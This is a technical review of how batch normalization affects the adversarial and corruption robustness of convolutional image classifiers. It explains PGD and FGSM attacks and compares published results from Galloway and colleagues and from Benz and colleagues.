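# Batch normalization and the adversarial vulnerability of image classifiers

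## What batch normalization does and how robustness is measured

Batch normalization (BN) is a neural network layer that shifts and rescales the numbers passing through it so that, over a small batch of training examples, they have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the layer in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training, and it became standard in convolutional networks, the image classifiers that slide small learned filters across a picture. Networks with BN usually label ordinary test images more accurately than networks without it. They also tend to be easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image, as Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) reported in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. Researchers have offered several explanations and do not agree on one. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to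 2022 and concern convolutional networks.

### The layer in training and at test time

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers (activations) that record how strongly one learned filter responds at each position. Training proceeds in steps, and each step uses a mini-batch, typically a few dozen to a few hundred images. Take one channel and let $h_1, \dots, h_m$ be all its activations in the mini-batch. BN computes their mean and variance,

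$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(h_i-\mu)^2,$$

and then replaces each activation by

$$\tilde h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta.$$

The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, one pair per channel, along with the network's other weights. In a convolutional layer, the $m$ values come from every position in every image, so with 128 images and a 16-by-16 grid, 32,768 activations share one mean and one variance.

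Suppose a channel has only four activations, one per image: 2, 4, 4 and 10. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 9. Ignoring $c$, BN subtracts 5 and divides by 3, which gives −1, −1/3, −1/3 and 5/3. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the layer outputs −1, 0, 0 and 3. With $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 5$, it would output the original numbers. Ioffe and Szegedy added the two parameters so that training can undo the normalization where that helps.

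If the fourth image is replaced with one whose activation is 2 instead of 10, the mean drops to 3 and the variance to 1. The second image's output (again with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$) moves from 0 to 2, even though the image itself is unchanged. In training mode, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy found that the resulting randomness helped the network generalize to new images.

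It would be awkward in a finished classifier, whose verdict on a photograph should not depend on which other photographs happen to arrive with it. During training the software therefore keeps averages of the batch means and variances, the running statistics, and in test mode the layer uses these stored numbers instead. Everything in the formula except $h$ is then constant, and BN reduces to a fixed affine map (a multiplication and an addition):

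$$\tilde h = a h + b, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+c}}, \qquad b = \beta - a\,\mu_{\text{run}}.$$

If the running mean is 4 and the running variance is 4, the channel in the example computes $0.75h - 2.5$, so a disturbance of 0.1 in the activation becomes 0.075. If the running variance were 0.25, the multiplier would be 3 and the same disturbance would become 0.3. The stored values stay the same whether the image is clean, noisy or under attack. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, observe that, strictly speaking, BN performs no normalization at test time.

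Other normalization layers use the same formula as batch normalization but compute the mean and variance over different activations. Layer normalization (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, *Layer Normalization*, 2016) takes one mean and one variance over all the channels and positions of a single image. Instance normalization (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, *Instance Normalization*, 2016), proposed for redrawing photographs in an artistic style, takes a separate mean and variance for each channel of each image. Group normalization, which Wu and He proposed, splits the channels into groups (32 by default) and takes a mean and variance over each group within one image. None of these layers depends on the rest of the batch, so they need no running statistics and do the same computation in training and at test time.

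BN is used because it speeds up training and improves accuracy. Ioffe and Szegedy tested it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Adding BN alone to their Inception network cut the training steps needed to reach 72.2% accuracy from 31 million to 13.3 million. Higher learning rates and some further changes cut the number to 2.1 million, and the most accurate single network reached 74.8%. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) note in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that there is no consensus on why BN speeds up training.

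Wu and He trained the same 50-layer network on ImageNet with BN and with three later normalization layers. At 32 images per processor, BN had the lowest error rate at 23.6%, compared with 24.1% for group normalization, 25.3% for layer normalization and 28.4% for instance normalization. BN does worse with small batches because the mean and variance become poor estimates. At two images per processor, its error rose to 34.7%, while group normalization's stayed at 24.1%.

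One of the changes Ioffe and Szegedy made alongside BN, cutting the network's weight decay to a fifth, matters for robustness. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2$, to the usual loss, so every update also shrinks the weights a little. It is one of the oldest ways to stop a network from fitting accidents of its training data. But shrinking all the weights that feed a BN layer by the same factor does not, in itself, change what the network computes. If those weights are multiplied by a factor $a>0$, the batch mean and standard deviation are multiplied by the same factor and the output stays the same (again ignoring $c$), or in Ioffe and Szegedy's notation, $\text{BN}((aW)u) = \text{BN}(Wu)$.

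### Adversarial perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier give the wrong label. "Small" needs a measure, and two are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

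An attack's perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm its perturbation may have. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

Budgets are easy to misread because papers use different units. Pixel values may run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. Galloway and colleagues standardized their datasets to zero mean and unit variance, so their L-infinity budget of 0.03 is in standard deviations, a smaller change than 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

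The relation between the norms also depends on image size. If all $d$ pixel values change by $\epsilon$, the change has L2 length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, has $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt d \approx 55$. Galloway and colleagues set their L2 budgets by this rule. Benz and colleagues instead used an L2 budget of 0.25 alongside an L-infinity budget of 1/255. These budgets roughly match on CIFAR-10, where changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 length of about 0.22. On an ImageNet image of the usual 224-by-224 size, the same change has length 1.5, six times the L2 budget, so robust accuracies under the two norms are not comparable there.

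*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of how invisible changes can have large effects. For a linear function $w^\top x$ with $n$ weights of average magnitude $\bar w$, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This changes the output by $\epsilon \bar w n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the budget stays fixed. With $n = 3{,}072$, $\bar w = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, the output shifts by about 0.92. If each pixel instead moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is around 0.017 when the weights all have equal magnitude. So a network can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel by no more than the noise did.

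### One-step attacks and PGD

Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances many are close enough to it for the same trick to work. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

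where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. For an L2 budget the step is $\epsilon$ times the gradient divided by its own L2 norm, a variant that the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes.

Where the loss surface curves, one large step can miss the worst point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

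$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection that brings the image back inside the budget around the original $x$. For the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps, and clipping keeps it from going higher. For the L2 norm, the attack divides the gradient by its length and shrinks the total change back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and often repeat the attack from several such points.

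PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues argued that it comes close. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for five images from each of two datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

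Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. The ideal version counts an image only if no perturbation within the budget changes the answer,

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, and since an actual attack may overlook a successful perturbation, the measured figure can only be too high. The size of the error can be considerable. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attack, at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It got 87.3% of clean images right, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A robust accuracy means little without the attack, the norm and the budget beside it.

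All of those attacks were white-box, meaning they used the gradients of the network under test. An attacker without access to those gradients can compute perturbations on another network, which may also fool the tested network. The tested network kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained copy.

### Common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests classifiers on ordinary image damage, which is more common than damage by an attacker. Its test sets cover 15 kinds of corruption in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity. ImageNet-C applies these corruptions to ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10-C applies them to CIFAR-10 images. Four extra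 kinds bring the total to 19. The tested networks should not have been trained on any of these corruptions.

Robustness to corruptions such as fog is measured as average accuracy over the corruptions, whereas robust accuracy measures performance under the worst-case change to each image within a budget that limits the size of the change. Fog is not designed to fool a particular classifier, but it can alter an image far more than an adversarial budget allows.

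Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, and average the ratios into a mean corruption error (mCE). Galloway and colleagues use "mCE" for the plain average error over all 19 kinds of corruption, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

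$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each training step attacks the mini-batch with PGD, computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and updates the weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, which slows training by adding seven gradient computations to each update. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. A network of the same design reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

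Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained networks to minimize an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on one-step attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this lowered the error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way can overfit to one-step attacks and show no robustness to PGD.

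### Robust and non-robust features

Accuracy measures how often a network classifies images correctly, but not what in an image the network relied on. To describe that, much of the literature uses definitions from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The definitions are for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

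A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

If the task is to tell cats from cars, a measure of how furry the image looks is useful.

A useful feature is robust (in full, $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$) if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

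This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the scale parameter in BN. The outline of a pair of ears would be a robust feature, since changing each pixel by a few levels out of 255 does not erase it.

A useful feature is non-robust if it is not $\gamma$-robust for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose cat photographs tended to contain a faint texture that changed pixel values by only one or two levels and was invisible to people. A classifier could use this texture to help recognize cats in clean images. But an attacker could cancel it in a photograph of a cat and add it to a photograph of a car, and the feature would then indicate the wrong class in both.

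For a linear feature $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ lowers $y f(x)$ by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights (this ignores the limits of the pixel range). The feature's correlation with the label under attack is therefore its clean correlation minus $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Suppose two features each have a clean correlation of 0.5, and the budget is 0.03. If a feature's absolute weights sum to 4, its correlation falls to 0.38 and it is robust. If they sum to 40, its correlation falls to −0.7 and it is not. Standard training does not favor either feature, because both lower the loss on clean images by the same amount. Whether a feature is robust also depends on the budget. At a budget of 1/255, the feature with the larger weights would keep a correlation of about 0.34 and count as robust.

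Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definitions are broader than the intuition behind them. The sum of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one can meet the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though only the robust part is predictive. They argue that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation for their results, because a classifier that had learned only from the useless part would not have worked on new images.

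## How much robustness is lost, and whether batch normalization is the cause

Most of the evidence comes from two studies, by Galloway and colleagues and by Benz and colleagues. Both compared networks with BN against unnormalized networks of the same design, attacking each with PGD after standard training. In every pair, the network with BN kept less of its accuracy under attack. The difference ranges from about 1 to about 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset, the architecture, and the attack's norm and budget.

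### The comparisons on one pixel scale

The budgets in the two studies are closer than they look. Galloway and colleagues attacked standardized images, whose pixel values they report as ranging from −1 to 1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from −2 to 2 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their L-infinity budget of 0.03 is therefore 1.5% of the range on SVHN, or 3.8 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and 1.9 levels on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet budget of 0.01 is 0.6 levels, less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. These conversions are approximate because the ranges are round numbers. Benz and colleagues used 1 level on all three datasets. All of these budgets are far below the 8 levels common in work on adversarial training.

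The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under L-infinity PGD, in percent, with the figure for the unnormalized network first. The rows with a budget of 1.0 come from Benz and colleagues, and the other rows come from Galloway and colleagues.

| Dataset and network | Budget (levels of 255) | Clean: without → with BN | Under PGD: without → with BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 3.8 | 92.6 → 94.5 | 27.1 → 10 |
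| SVHN, VGG11 | 1.0 | 95.4 → 96.3 | 83.2 → 77.5 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 1.0 | 95.8 → 96.4 | 82.8 → 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 1.9 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.9 | 94.6 → 95.9 | 20.3 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 1.0 | 90.1 → 92.5 | 70.5 → 63.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1.0 | 91.9 → 93.7 | 63.2 → 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.0 | 92.2 → 95.6 | 49.3 → 36.4 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 (top-5) | 0.6 | 90.4 → 91.5 | 32.8 → 22.0 |
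| ImageNet, ResNet50 (top-1) | 1.0 | 71.6 → 76.5 | 2.2 → 0.5 |

Galloway and colleagues tested VGG, a family of plain networks in which each layer feeds only the next. They chose it because its designers developed it independently of BN, so removing BN does not damage a design built around it. On SVHN, they trained an eight-layer VGG for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) from each of five random seeds. BN raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy under L-infinity PGD by 17 points. Under an L2 attack, accuracy was 22.0% without BN and 1.6% with it.

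On CIFAR-10, BN raised the same architecture's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and again lowered its accuracy under L-infinity PGD, by 17 points. Galloway and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images for the same ten classes. BN raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 15, so the loss is not specific to the original test images.

For ImageNet they downloaded pretrained VGG networks of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers from torchvision, a public library that offers each one with and without BN. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. BN raised clean accuracy by about 1 point at each depth and lowered accuracy under PGD by 8.5 to 11.0 points. When only the highest-scoring class counted (top-1), the drop under PGD was 2.4 to 4.2 points. Benz and colleagues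 also took their ImageNet VGG networks from torchvision, so the two studies' agreement on those networks is a check on the attacks but hardly on the training.

Benz and colleagues trained most of their other networks themselves. On ImageNet, their L2 results, at a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, are more informative than their L-infinity results, which are close to zero for every network. Under the L2 attack, ResNet50's accuracy was 28.0% without BN and 19.5% with it, and ResNet18's was 30.4% without BN and 16.8% with it. Across their nine pairs of networks, BN lowered accuracy under the L2 attack by 5 to 20 points. They report one figure per network with no error range, so the smaller gaps are less certain. The gaps in the SVHN and CIFAR-10 results of Galloway and colleagues are mostly many times the standard error.

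### Noise and other corruptions

Random noise also hurts networks with BN more than networks without it, at least on small images. Galloway and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in standardized units, or about 32 pixel levels on CIFAR-10 and 64 on SVHN. This noise is far larger than any of the adversarial budgets. BN lowered accuracy on the noisy images by about 6 percentage points for VGG8 on both datasets and by about 12 for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

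The pattern does not hold on ImageNet. BN raised accuracy on noisy images by 4.7 points for VGG16 and 3.9 for VGG19, and changed it by less than 1 point for the two shallower networks. Yet it lowered accuracy under PGD for all four. BN therefore does not simply make networks more sensitive to any disturbance of the pixels.

Galloway and colleagues tested VGG8, VGG13 and the WideResNet, with and without BN, on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. On the four noise corruptions (Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle), each network made more errors with BN than without it at all five severity levels. VGG13 lost the most accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, its accuracy averaged over the severity levels was 64.5% without BN and 43.6% with it, and the gap was 26 to 28 percentage points at the three highest levels.

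Averaged over all 19 corruptions, BN raised the error by only 1.9 points for VGG8, 2.0 for VGG13 and 1.6 for the WideResNet. Noise accounts for most or all of that increase. Averaged over the fifteen corruptions other than the four noise types, BN raised VGG8's error by about 0.6 points and lowered the error of VGG13 and the WideResNet by about 1.4 and 0.5. Galloway and colleagues call the VGG8 results for many corruptions a coin toss, because the random error was as large as the difference being measured.

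For some corruptions, BN helps one architecture and hurts another. VGG8 lost 4.4 points more to reduced contrast with BN than without it, while the WideResNet did 4.9 points better with BN. Benz and colleagues found that VGG16 networks with normalization did worse on noise but better on fog and contrast, which they interpreted as a sign of which features the networks use. The claim that BN lowers robustness to common corruptions is therefore too broad, since on CIFAR-10-C the loss is consistent only for noise.

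### Is the loss only the price of higher accuracy?

In nearly all of these pairs, the network with BN is also more accurate on clean images, which suggests that BN may increase vulnerability only because it raises accuracy. A network may well gain clean accuracy by learning more non-robust features, which would make it easier to attack. If so, any other method that raised accuracy as much would reduce robustness as much. Benz and colleagues describe the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as widely recognized.

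Some of the evidence fits this well. Galloway and colleagues trained unnormalized VGG networks of 8, 11 and 13 layers on CIFAR-10. As depth increased, clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.4% to 91.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 55.6% to 53.7% to 40.3%. Linear interpolation between the 11-layer and 13-layer results gives about 46% accuracy under PGD for an unnormalized network with 91.2% clean accuracy. VGG11 with BN has that clean accuracy and scored 43.8% under PGD, only 2 points lower.

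If BN reduced robustness only by raising clean accuracy, networks with the same clean accuracy should be about equally robust, with or without BN. The two studies contain several pairs with nearly the same clean accuracy. The L2 rows are from Benz and colleagues and the rest from Galloway and colleagues, at the budgets given earlier. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack.

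| Dataset and attack | Without BN | With BN | Advantage without BN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | VGG11: 90.4 / 53.7 | VGG8: 90.5 / 40.6 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | VGG13: 91.7 / 40.3 | VGG11: 91.2 / 43.8 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | VGG16: 91.9 / 34.0 | VGG11: 92.5 / 39.3 | −5.3 |
| ImageNet (top-5), L-infinity | VGG16: 90.4 / 32.8 | VGG13: 90.4 / 20.6 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet (top-1), L2 | ResNet50: 71.6 / 28.0 | ResNet18: 70.5 / 16.8 | 11.2 |
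| ImageNet (top-1), L2 | VGG16: 71.6 / 15.6 | ResNet18: 70.5 / 16.8 | −1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | VGG8, 350 epochs: 89.3 / 55.6 | VGG8, 150 epochs: 88.7 / 35.7 | 19.9 |

The first and fifth rows match networks on accuracy by comparing different depths or types, which also affect robustness. In these rows, the networks without BN are within about a point of the accuracy of those with BN and keep 11 to 13 points more under attack. Taken alone, these results look like a refutation, but going from 11 to 13 layers without BN lowers accuracy under attack as much as BN does in the first row. In other pairings, such as the second, third and sixth rows, the network with BN is more robust.

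The last row avoids the problem. Both networks have the VGG8 architecture and started at a learning rate of 0.01. Galloway and colleagues trained the network with BN for 150 epochs at a fixed rate, and the unnormalized one for 350 epochs, reducing the rate twice. The unnormalized network was slightly more accurate on clean images and 20 points more accurate under attack. The extra training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the longer schedule added less than 3 points to the unnormalized network's robust accuracy.

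On ImageNet, VGG networks with BN were also less robust as a group. The four without BN had accuracies between 29.2% and 37.1% under PGD, and the four with BN had accuracies between 20.6% and 26.1%, even though the clean accuracies of the two groups overlap. VGG19 without BN had higher accuracy than VGG13 with BN, both on clean images and under PGD. In a small fully connected network that Galloway and colleagues trained on MNIST digits, BN reduced accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9% but left clean accuracy unchanged to within the error.

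In a further test, Benz and colleagues trained the same architectures with instance normalization (IN), layer normalization (LN) or group normalization (GN) in place of batch normalization, and attacked them with L2 PGD. Each cell again gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and network | None | BN | IN | LN | GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 95.4 / 63.9 | 96.3 / 51.2 | 95.9 / 45.8 | 96.3 / 56.8 | 96.3 / 56.4 |
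| SVHN, VGG16 | 95.8 / 62.2 | 96.4 / 52.9 | 96.6 / 47.4 | 96.2 / 59.6 | 96.2 / 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90.1 / 51.3 | 92.5 / 39.3 | 88.4 / 31.4 | 90.5 / 42.4 | 90.7 / 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.9 / 34.0 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 90.7 / 13.4 | 92.5 / 28.9 | 92.8 / 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 93.4 / 10.8 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 92.6 / 6.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 66.5 / 30.4 | 70.5 / 16.8 | 63.1 / 14.3 | 68.4 / 19.7 | 69.0 / 19.8 |
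| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 71.6 / 28.0 | 76.5 / 19.5 | 68.0 / 13.7 | 71.1 / 17.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |

All 28 networks with a normalization layer were less robust than the unnormalized network in the same row. In six cases, the layer also lowered clean accuracy. Three of these were on CIFAR-10: instance normalization in VGG11 and VGG16, and layer normalization in ResNet50. The ResNet50 lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 22 points of accuracy under attack. Group normalization in ResNet50 barely changed clean accuracy, from 92.2% to 92.6%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 29.2% to 6.4%.

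The trade-off is probably real and may account for a good part of the gap in some pairs, notably on CIFAR-10, but it does not account for all of it. A defender of the trade-off could answer that a layer poorly suited to an architecture might reduce both clean accuracy and robustness. That would explain a loss of a few points, but a 1.8-point drop in clean accuracy does not by itself explain a 22-point drop under attack, nor does it explain the cases where clean accuracy hardly changed.

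In the same table, layer, instance and group normalization also lower robustness. These methods do not use the rest of the batch, so BN's use of the mini-batch cannot fully explain the loss.

### Learning rate, depth and architecture

BN allows training at higher learning rates, so the higher learning rate, rather than BN itself, could be causing the loss of robustness. In their experiment on depth, Galloway and colleagues used an initial rate of 0.1 for the VGG networks with BN and 0.01 for those without. That experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of BN from that of the learning rate, and the same limitation applies to the first two rows of the table of matched pairs.

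Their other VGG experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10 used a learning rate of 0.01 for the networks with and without BN, and the gap was 17 points on each dataset. With the higher rate for BN and the longer schedule for both networks, the gap for VGG8 on CIFAR-10 was 15 points, so the higher rate did not cause it. Benz and colleagues also list a single rate of 0.01 for their VGG networks on both datasets, with the same batch size, weight decay and number of epochs. Using the same rate does not make the comparison perfectly equal, because the effect of a step on a layer before BN depends on the size of that layer's weights, but the gap appears at both of the rates tried with BN.

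Nothing comparable is possible for the ImageNet VGG networks, because the library's developers did not supply the training settings with them. Galloway and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is not sensitive to such settings. However, the settings may have differed between the versions with and without BN, and this possibility weakens the ImageNet comparison.

BN also makes it possible to train deeper networks that otherwise fail to learn, but in experiments by Galloway and colleagues the extra depth did not restore the lost robustness. On CIFAR-10, the deepest VGG they could train without BN had 13 layers, and one of its ten random seeds did no better than chance. With BN they trained networks of 16 and 19 layers, which had 28.9% and 30.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 40.3% for the 13-layer network without BN. On SVHN, their first attempt to train a network deeper than eight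 layers without BN failed. The deeper networks with BN had 19% to 24% accuracy under attack, more than VGG8 with BN but less than the 27.1% of VGG8 without it.

Architecture alone can matter as much as BN. ResNets and WideResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNets of Galloway and colleagues were much weaker under attack than VGG8, whether or not they used BN throughout. VGG8 with BN kept 35.7% accuracy, while the WideResNet with almost all its BN layers removed kept 20.3%. Galloway and colleagues suggest that later work should isolate the role of skip connections. On ImageNet, which architecture is more robust depends on the norm used in the attack. Without BN, ResNet18 kept 30.4% accuracy under the L2 attack of Benz and colleagues and VGG16 kept 15.6%, but under their L-infinity attack ResNet18 kept 1.2% and VGG16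 kept 1.8%. Because of differences like these, the effect of BN can be judged well only by comparing networks with the same architecture.

The WideResNet comparison is between a network with many BN layers and a network with one BN layer and a different initialization. Very deep residual networks are hard to train without normalization, so Galloway and colleagues used Fixup, which rescales the initial weights to keep training stable. Their Fixup network still has a BN layer just before the final classification layer. The gap between the two networks was 5.4 points under L-infinity PGD and 1.1 points under L2, where the accuracy of both had already fallen below 10%.

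That probably understates the effect of removing BN altogether. Galloway and colleagues found that a single BN layer was enough to make their fully connected networks severely vulnerable. Benz and colleagues removed BN completely from ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and found a gap of 13 points under the L-infinity attack and 20 under L2, though they used a different network and budgets.

### Weak attacks and misleading gradients

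If a network's gradients are tiny or point in unhelpful directions, PGD fails and the network looks more robust than it is, a problem known as gradient masking. Unnormalized networks might look robust only because their gradients are less useful to an attacker.

Galloway and colleagues checked this in three ways, with mixed success. First, they compared PGD on SVHN with a weaker variant that took steps half as large. The stronger attack lowered accuracy from 31.3% to 27.1% for the unnormalized network and from 15% to 10% for the network with BN, leaving a gap of 17 points. Second, they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 and halved the step size for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell only from 28.9% to 28.5%, but that network had BN, and the suspicion is about networks without it.

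The third check used transferred perturbations, which do not depend on the gradients of the network being tested. Galloway and colleagues computed perturbations on the 11-layer ImageNet VGG, with and without BN, and applied them to the other VGG networks. When the source had BN and the target did not, the target's top-1 accuracy was 10.5 to 16.4 points higher than when the roles were reversed. They concluded that gradient masking does not explain the ImageNet results.

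However, the comparison changes both the source of the perturbations and the target. Against perturbations made on the unnormalized VGG11, the unnormalized VGG13 kept 37.8% and VGG13 with BN kept 42.9%. Against perturbations made on VGG11 with BN, the order reversed, with figures of 58.2% and 45.0%. Averaged over the two sources, the unnormalized network's advantage is about 4 points at 13 layers, 1 point at 16 and zero at 19. The test therefore partly measured how much better perturbations made on unnormalized networks transfer, an effect Benz and colleagues also found.

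The same data contain a better argument against gradient masking. If the gradients of the unnormalized VGG11 were useless, attacks computed on another network would lower its accuracy more than attacks computed on VGG11 itself. Instead, perturbations from its own gradients left it with 1.2% top-1 accuracy, while perturbations from the version with BN left it with 58.8%.

The usual training loss flattens out when a network is very confident, and its gradient can become too small to guide an attack. Carlini and Wagner's loss (CW) instead uses the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Benz and colleagues ran PGD with both losses, under both norms, on nine pairs of networks, and BN lowered robust accuracy in all 36 comparisons.

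The size of the gap was less stable. Under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, switching to the CW loss cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 without BN from 29.2% to 17.1%, but that of the version with BN only from 9.2% to 8.7%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. For VGG16, the switch mainly lowered the accuracy of the network with BN, and the gap grew from 5 points to 10. The direction of the effect stays the same under a better attack, but an individual gap can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

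Galloway and colleagues report that VGG8 scored 5.9 points lower with BN than without it under an L2 attack on CIFAR-10, but this gap is not a reliable measure. Their L2 budget allows every perturbation that their L-infinity budget allows, so accuracy under the strongest L2 attack can't be higher than under the strongest L-infinity attack. Yet VGG8 without BN scored 65.6% under the L2 attack and 52.9% under L-infinity, and VGG8 with BN scored 59.7% and 35.7%. The L2 attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked, or run with weaker settings than stated.

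A one-step attack reverses the result. When Benz and colleagues attacked their three CIFAR-10 networks with the fast gradient sign method at 4 levels, BN appeared to make all of them more robust.

| CIFAR-10 network | Without BN | With BN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 32.5% | 40.9% |
| VGG16 | 23.3% | 51.3% |
| ResNet50 | 28.2% | 38.1% |

They attribute this to the loss of a network with BN being less linear around an image, which weakens a one-step attack more than it weakens PGD. The budget was also four times that of their PGD experiments, so both the attack and the budget changed. But Galloway and colleagues found the usual gap with PGD at 1.9 levels on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on SVHN, which makes the attack the more likely reason. Testing BN with only a one-step attack would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing it with PGD. Their explanation also implies that gradients are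 less reliable over a long step in networks with BN, which is the reverse of the original worry.

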